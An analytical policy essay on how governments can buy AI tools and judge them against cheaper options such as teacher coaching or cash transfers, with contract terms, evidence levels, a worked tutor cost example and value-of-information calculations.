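Better contract terms can reduce a supplier's reward for getting in early. The World Bank recommends that the government own the records, corrections and settings, in formats it can move to another supplier. If this cut the cost of switching from $150,000 to $50,000 in the tutoring example, the first supplier could charge at most $450,000 without losing the tender. The ministry needs these terms in place before the free pilot begins, because afterwards the supplier has no reason to agree to them.

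Short contracts help because the best model today may not be the best in a year. The World Bank advises governments to avoid exclusive deals, limit price rises and keep the right to hold a new tender. It is strictest about systems that check identities or decide who gets benefits, where being stuck with a failing supplier does the most harm. But a supplier with only a year to recover its set-up expenses will charge more per year, and the ministry must run tenders more often. A longer contract with an exit right may be the better compromise if the ministry keeps a working fallback, so that it can use that right.

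Under payment by results, the supplier earns its full fee only if pupils learn more or clinics find more cases. With usage-based pricing, by contrast, the supplier earns the same whether a conversation is useful or not. A fee per pupil has the same weakness, since the supplier would have been paid in full for the many pupils in Tennessee who ignored their tutor. But paying for results requires someone independent to measure them against a fair comparison, and most poorer governments have little capacity for that. Without a fair comparison, a supplier could earn its fee by choosing schools that were already improving.

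Rwanda's agencies can invite solutions to a public problem instead of specifying the technology, and firms compete through staged milestones. The scheme is meant to give start-ups and local innovators a chance against large foreign suppliers, but it could also help stop AI from crowding out cheaper interventions. For example, providers of a coaching programme could bid on a tender for better maths results, but not on one for an AI tutor.

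Small countries may struggle to get any of these terms from large companies, since even the US government has met resistance. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of GSA's draft standard clause for AI contracts. One objection was that the clause might exclude open-source AI. The public may share that concern, because a buyer who can switch to an open model is harder to overcharge. Governments with less bargaining power could buy together, as poorer countries do for vaccines through Gavi. They could also promise in advance to buy any tool that meets a common standard for moving data and switching supplier.

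These rights are of little use unless someone in government understands the system and can act. The World Bank reports that governments that give their digital teams authority over AI purchases tend to get much better outcomes. It points to Brazil, where qualified in-house teams have a strong role in the gov.br platform, which has more than 156 million registered users and offers over 4,000 services. Well-run governments may also be more likely to trust their digital staff, so the authority may not be the whole cause. A digital team can refuse a bad contract or change supplier, but it often cannot move the money to teacher coaching, because that budget belongs to another part of the ministry.

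## How should an AI proposal be compared with its alternatives?

An education ministry's digital team can choose between two AI tutors, but only someone who controls both budgets can choose between an AI tutor and coaching for teachers. That person, usually a senior official or someone in the finance ministry, should compare the options before anyone writes a tender. Five steps are enough:

1. State the outcome that the money should improve.
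2. Name the best option without AI, and a do-minimum option, which is the least the ministry would do anyway.
3. Estimate the lifetime cost of each option.
4. Judge the evidence that each option improves the outcome.
5. Buy the AI system, test it or decline it.

### Outcomes, rivals and costs

The options to compare depend on the proposal's stated outcome. The World Bank describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps community health workers spot high-risk pregnancies. The chatbot has few alternatives if the aim is to identify more of these pregnancies, but if the aim is to prevent deaths, one alternative is paying for women's transport to a clinic. Where women have no transport, the chatbot could identify every high-risk pregnancy without preventing any deaths.

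The second step follows the World Bank's rule of comparing AI with the best available alternative. That alternative may itself be weak, so the comparison also includes a do-minimum option. An AI tutor could beat a useless coaching programme and still be a waste of money, and the ministry would find this out only by comparing both with ordinary lessons.

Few lower-income governments evaluate AI in this way, and more than half of those in the World Bank's survey had no method of evaluating it at all.

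Lifetime cost includes adapting the system to the local language and curriculum, training staff, paying usage fees, keeping devices online and eventually leaving the supplier. It also includes checking the system's output, which is easy to forget. Experts can judge a random sample of cases by hand and compare their decisions with the AI's, but this takes a lot of skilled time. Some early spending lowers later costs. For example, a version that works by voice or text message costs more to build, but it can reach people without smartphones and reduce the cost of each extra user.

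### Four levels of evidence

*An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* (Abrol, Chia and colleagues) sorts the evidence about an AI tool into four levels. The Agency Fund, a charitable fund, started the framework and developed it with J-PAL and the Center for Global Development. The Center's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) sets a minimum test for each level.

The last column of the table shows the progress of FarmerChat, an AI adviser from the organisation Digital Green. FarmerChat has about 1.6 million users in six countries. The figures come from the Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*.

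| Level | Question | Minimum test | FarmerChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the AI give good answers? | Experts check its answers to 30 to 50 varied questions | On one crop test, the share of correct advice it retrieved rose from 0.26 to over 0.5 |
| Product | Do people use it and come back? | Log first use and repeat use automatically | Shorter registration raised completed sign-ups by 21% |
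| User | Do people think or act differently? | One measure of behaviour and a short survey | About 7 in 10 surveyed users in Kenya said they had acted on its advice |
| Impact | Do incomes, health or learning improve? | A comparison group, a fixed version of the tool and cost data | Randomised trials under way |

The lower levels are most useful for rejecting a tool. A ministry can find out cheaply, within weeks, whether a tool gives bad answers or nobody opens it, and in either case it won't improve anyone's life.

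Good results at the lower levels are much weaker evidence for a tool. In the Nigerian clinics, health workers said a language model helped them in 95 percent of visits, yet their care plans barely improved. The FarmerChat survey could mislead in the same way, because some farmers might have done the same thing without the advice. Digital Green's chief executive, who co-wrote the article, accepts that the survey can't replace a trial.

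Usage data also belongs in the cost estimate. The Agency Fund (2025) recommends recording what it costs to get a user through each stage, from signing up to coming back regularly. If an AI tutor costs $12 for each enrolled pupil and 40 percent of those pupils use it every week, it costs $30 per weekly user.

Developers rarely work through the levels in order. Fuletra and You (2026), in *How AI evaluation works in practice*, interviewed organisations that build AI for health, justice and public services. Many started with whatever was most likely to make the project fail, such as a safety problem or a lack of interest from users. They mostly relied on quick proxies for impact, because trials were slow and expensive. One group that works on court backlogs treats productivity gains as a sign of better access to justice. Such a proxy may be good enough for deciding which feature to fix next,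 but not for deciding whether a government should spend millions.

A ministry should require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. A meeting-summary tool that costs a few cents and is easy to switch off needs only the first two levels of evidence. A system that decides who receives benefits needs much more. The World Bank describes a government system that denied subsidised grain to a 67-year-old widow because it had wrongly matched her late husband, a street vendor, with a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. Investigators later found thousands of wrongful exclusions. A test on 50 typical cases could easily miss an error like that.

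### When the model changes before the trial ends

Some people who work on AI tools object that trials take so long that the tested version is obsolete by the time the results arrive. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* accepts the problem and recommends a cycle of evaluations. The developer first checks that the model and product work, then runs an impact trial. The developer then compares each new version with the old one in an A/B test, which assigns users to one of the two at random. If the final outcome takes too long to appear, the developer uses an early measure that predicted it in the first trial. When the product, its users or the alternatives have changed a lot, the developer runs a new impact trial.

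Suppose the first trial finds that version one of an AI tutor adds 0.10 SD compared with ordinary lessons. In later A/B tests, version two beats version one by 0.03 SD, and version three beats version two by 0.02 SD. Adding these gains gives a rough estimate that version three adds 0.15 SD compared with ordinary lessons.

IDinsight warns that adding gains in this way depends on strong assumptions. For example, pupils without the tutor may have started using free chatbots at home. The gap between them and pupils with the tutor could then have shrunk even though the tutor got better. An A/B test can't detect this, because everyone in it has some version of the tutor. The Center for Global Development therefore recommends keeping a group that doesn't get the product, as well as recording which version each user had.

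Much of what a trial measures doesn't depend on the model. Teachers still have to find time for the AI tutor, computers have to work, and pupils have to ask it questions, which many pupils in Tennessee hardly did. The results for a coaching group also remain useful when a company releases a new model, so after measuring coaching once, a ministry knows roughly what any later AI tutor has to beat.

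Anyone who dismisses a disappointing trial of the tutor because it is a year old must also dismiss an impressive trial of the same age. A ministry also cannot assume that every update is an improvement, since the World Bank notes that consecutive versions of a model can answer the same question differently.

### The trial that would settle the question

The most informative trial for a ministry would randomly assign schools to an AI tutor, a cheaper option scaled up until it costs the same per pupil, or ordinary lessons. Comparing the tutor with the cheaper option would show which is the better buy. Without the ordinary-lessons group, the ministry couldn't tell whether either was worth buying.

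Making the costs equal is difficult because nobody knows exactly what a programme will cost until it is over. McIntosh and Zeitlin (2023), in *Cash versus Kind*, found a good solution while testing Gikuriro, a child nutrition programme in Rwanda that combined nutrition lessons, farming support, savings groups and hygiene training. The trial covered 248 villages and enrolled poor households with a pregnant woman or a child under five. Some villages got Gikuriro, some got cash from GiveDirectly, and others got nothing until the study ended.

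The researchers randomly varied the size of the cash payments around Gikuriro's expected cost. Once they knew the actual cost, they could estimate what a payment of that size would have achieved. For example, if payments of $100 raise household consumption by 5 percent and payments of $150 raise it by 8 percent, a programme that costs $130 should be compared with a $130 payment, which would raise consumption by about 6.8 percent.

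Gikuriro cost $124 per household according to the abstract, or $142 according to the introduction. After 13 months, it had increased savings but not improved consumption, diet, wealth, child growth or anaemia. Cash of equal cost raised consumption significantly more and led families to pay off debts and acquire more assets, but it didn't improve the main child outcomes either. A much larger cash payment, costing $517 per household, improved diets and consumption, reduced child deaths and raised measures of child growth by about 0.1 SD.

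The design somewhat disadvantaged Gikuriro. Cash started arriving soon after the first survey, while the programme came later, and a year may be too short for nutrition lessons to affect children's growth. The trial also did not test a more expensive version of Gikuriro against the large payment. But it showed officials that, for the cost of one large payment, they could reach about four households with smaller ones that did little for children. A test of Gikuriro alone would not have shown them this choice.

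McIntosh and Zeitlin's *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness* applied the same method to job training for poor young Rwandans. The training increased productive hours, assets, savings and well-being, so it would have looked like a success in a trial without a cash group. Cash grants of equal cost improved all of those outcomes, as well as income, consumption and wealth, and were a better use of the money.

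Cash is a natural benchmark for AI tools that aim to make households better off, such as farming advice. It is a poor benchmark for AI tutors because it does little for test scores per dollar, but the same method works with coaching as the benchmark. A ministry could randomly vary the number of coaching visits so that the cost of coaching ranges from slightly below the AI tutor's expected cost to slightly above it.

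### A worked proposal

Suppose a company offers an education ministry an AI maths tutor for $4 per pupil a year. The ministry has $1.2 million a year for four years and 200,000 pupils in the first year of secondary school, half of them in schools with working computers. The numbers in this example are invented, but the learning gains are in line with the trials.

The outcome is the score on the ministry's maths exam. The best option without AI is a coaching package of lesson guides, printed exercises and visits from a coach, which costs $8 per pupil a year. The do-minimum option is ordinary lessons. The AI programme and the coaching package both fit into existing maths lessons, so neither needs extra teaching hours.

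| Lifetime cost of the tutor for 100,000 pupils a year | Four years |
|---|---|
| Setting up, adapting to the curriculum, training teachers | $1.0 million |
| Usage fees at $4 per pupil | $1.6 million |
| Repairs, electricity and internet | $1.2 million |
| Staff who support schools and check the tutor's answers | $0.8 million |
| Moving records and retraining at the end | $0.2 million |
| Total | $4.8 million |

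The tutor costs $12 per pupil a year, three times the quoted price. The budget would pay for the tutor for all 100,000 pupils in schools with computers, or for coaching for 150,000 pupils in schools with or without computers.

The ministry's best guess is that the tutor adds 0.12 SD per pupil, the average in the World Bank's pooled results. It assumes that coaching adds 0.10 SD, far less than it did in Kenya's primary schools, because there is less evidence on coaching in secondary schools. Multiplying by the number of pupils each would reach gives a total gain of 12,000 SD a year for the tutor and 15,000 for coaching. The tutor would need to add 0.15 SD per pupil to match coaching.

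Any of those guesses could be wrong, so the next table changes one at a time and shows how far ahead (+) or behind (−) the tutor would then be.

| Input | Range | Tutor's lead at low end | Tutor's lead at high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor's gain per pupil | 0.08 to 0.24 SD | −7,000 | +9,000 |
| Coaching's gain per pupil | 0.05 to 0.15 SD | +4,500 | −10,500 |
| Tutor's cost per pupil | $10 to $16 | −500 | −6,000 |
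| Coaching's cost per pupil | $7 to $9 | −5,100 | −1,300 |

The tutor would cost $10 if schools were going to pay $2 of the repair and internet costs anyway, and $16 if the company doubled its fee. Neither change would alter the decision. Even at $10, the ministry could spend the money left over on coaching for 25,000 other pupils. The fee would have to fall from $4 to below $1.60 before price alone put the tutor ahead. A different estimate of how much pupils learn from either programme could change the decision, so better evidence on learning would help the ministry more than a modest discount.

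The totals also don't show who benefits. Buying the tutor would do nothing for the 100,000 pupils in schools without computers, who are probably poorer. Coaching could reach all of them and 50,000 others. If the ministry values a gain in those schools one and a half times as much as a gain elsewhere, coaching's total rises to 20,000, and the tutor has to add 0.20 SD per pupil to match it. The tutor's average gain could also hide a very small gain for the weakest pupils, as in Sierra Leone.

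An AI programme can also harm people outside it. The World Bank warns that schools with AI tools might attract better staff, which would leave pupils elsewhere doubly disadvantaged. Evaluators would not see this in the participating schools' exam scores, but they might see it in records of teachers changing schools.

### Buy, test or decline

A test is valuable only if its result could change what the ministry does. Economists call the expected improvement in the decision the value of information. A simplified version of the example shows how to calculate it.

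Suppose the tutor is either strong, adding 0.24 SD, or ordinary, adding 0.08. If the chance that it is strong, p, is 25 percent, its average gain is 0.12 SD, the ministry's best guess. Compared with coaching, a strong tutor would produce an extra 9,000 SD a year across all pupils (G), and an ordinary one would produce 7,000 less (L). Buying it now has an expected result of:

pG − (1 − p)L = 2,250 − 5,250 = −3,000

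Now suppose the ministry runs a trial and buys the tutor only if it does well. The trial recognises a strong tutor 80 percent of the time (s) and mistakes an ordinary tutor for a strong one 10 percent of the time (f). The expected result is:

psG − (1 − p)fL = 1,800 − 525 = 1,275

The value of the trial is this figure minus the best the ministry could do without a trial, which is zero here because it would choose coaching. If the ministry then runs the better programme for four years, the trial is worth 5,100 SD. Coaching costs $80 per SD ($8 divided by 0.10), so the same gain from coaching would cost $408,000. The trial would therefore be worth buying at $200,000 but not at $500,000. Even a trial that never made mistakes would be worth only $720,000.

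The right choice depends on how promising the tutor looked to begin with.

| Chance that the tutor is strong | Buying now | Testing first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −6,200 | −305 | Decline |
| 25% | −3,000 | +1,275 | Test |
| 50% | +1,000 | +3,250 | Test |
| 90% | +7,400 | +6,410 | Buy |

The trial would not change the ministry's decision at either 5 percent or 90 percent. At 5 percent, a good result would more often be a false positive than a true one, so the ministry should choose coaching whatever the trial found. At 90 percent, it should buy the tutor even after a disappointing result.

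An unproven tool is therefore worth piloting when officials are unsure whether it works, many people could eventually use it, and the pilot costs little compared with the full programme. The same trial would be worth only about $41,000 in a country with a tenth as many pupils, which would do better to share the cost with its neighbours or wait for their results.

The pilot also has to be able to distinguish a strong tutor from an ordinary one. Suppose a pilot has no comparison group and looks like a success 90 percent of the time, whichever kind of tutor it tests. A ministry that trusted it would be 2,700 SD a year worse off on average than if it had chosen coaching without a pilot.

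Abrol and colleagues describe how the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo piloted Letrus, an AI platform that gives feedback on pupils' essays, alongside a randomised trial. Pupils who used it scored higher on national writing tests, and the state then introduced it statewide.

### What a portfolio of pilots can return

Even well-chosen pilots usually lead to little, so a funder should judge them as a group. The best evidence comes from Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), a fund inside USAID that gave small grants for pilots and larger ones for ideas that had passed a test. *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics* (Kremer 2023) presents results for the first 41 innovations DIV backed, between 2010 and 2012.

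The portfolio of 41 innovations cost $16 million, including administration. Kremer and colleagues estimated the benefits of only five, which had produced net benefits of $281 million by 2019, or at least $17 for every dollar spent on all 41. According to the Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)*, the five were cheap glasses, safety stickers for minibuses, dispensers that treat drinking water, software for community health workers and a digital system for monitoring attendance.

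A few winners produced nearly all of the measured return. The glasses accounted for $31.8 million and the stickers, which encourage passengers in Kenyan minibuses to complain about dangerous driving, for $2.6 million. The other three must have produced almost $247 million, or 88 percent of the total. Duflo and Kremer (2023) compare this with venture capital, where a few "superstar" investments pay for many that fail.

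About four of the 24 pilot grants led to something that reached more than a million people. If AI pilots succeeded at that rate, independently of one another, a ministry that ran one would have a 17 percent chance of such a success, and a fund that ran ten would have an 84 percent chance of at least one. This is a reason for small countries to pool their pilots, though reaching a million people doesn't prove that a tool helped them.

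The 17-to-1 return is impressive, but the estimate has two weaknesses. Kremer was DIV's scientific director and helped to develop some of the innovations. The calculation also assigns DIV a share of the benefits equal to its share of the funding, which doesn't show what would have happened without its money. If other funders would have provided the money, DIV made less difference than the figure implies. However, the calculation leaves out any benefits from the other 36 innovations.

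USAID's closure ended DIV's government funding in 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that DIV reopened in February 2026 as an independent nonprofit, the DIV Fund, with $48 million from two private donors.

The return also doesn't justify a fund that backs only AI, because DIV accepted ideas of every kind. Three of its five measured winners were stickers, water dispensers and glasses. It also supported early work on targeted instruction in India, which Duflo and Kremer credit with helping to persuade Zambia to adopt the method almost nationwide. An AI-only fund could not have supported any of these four.
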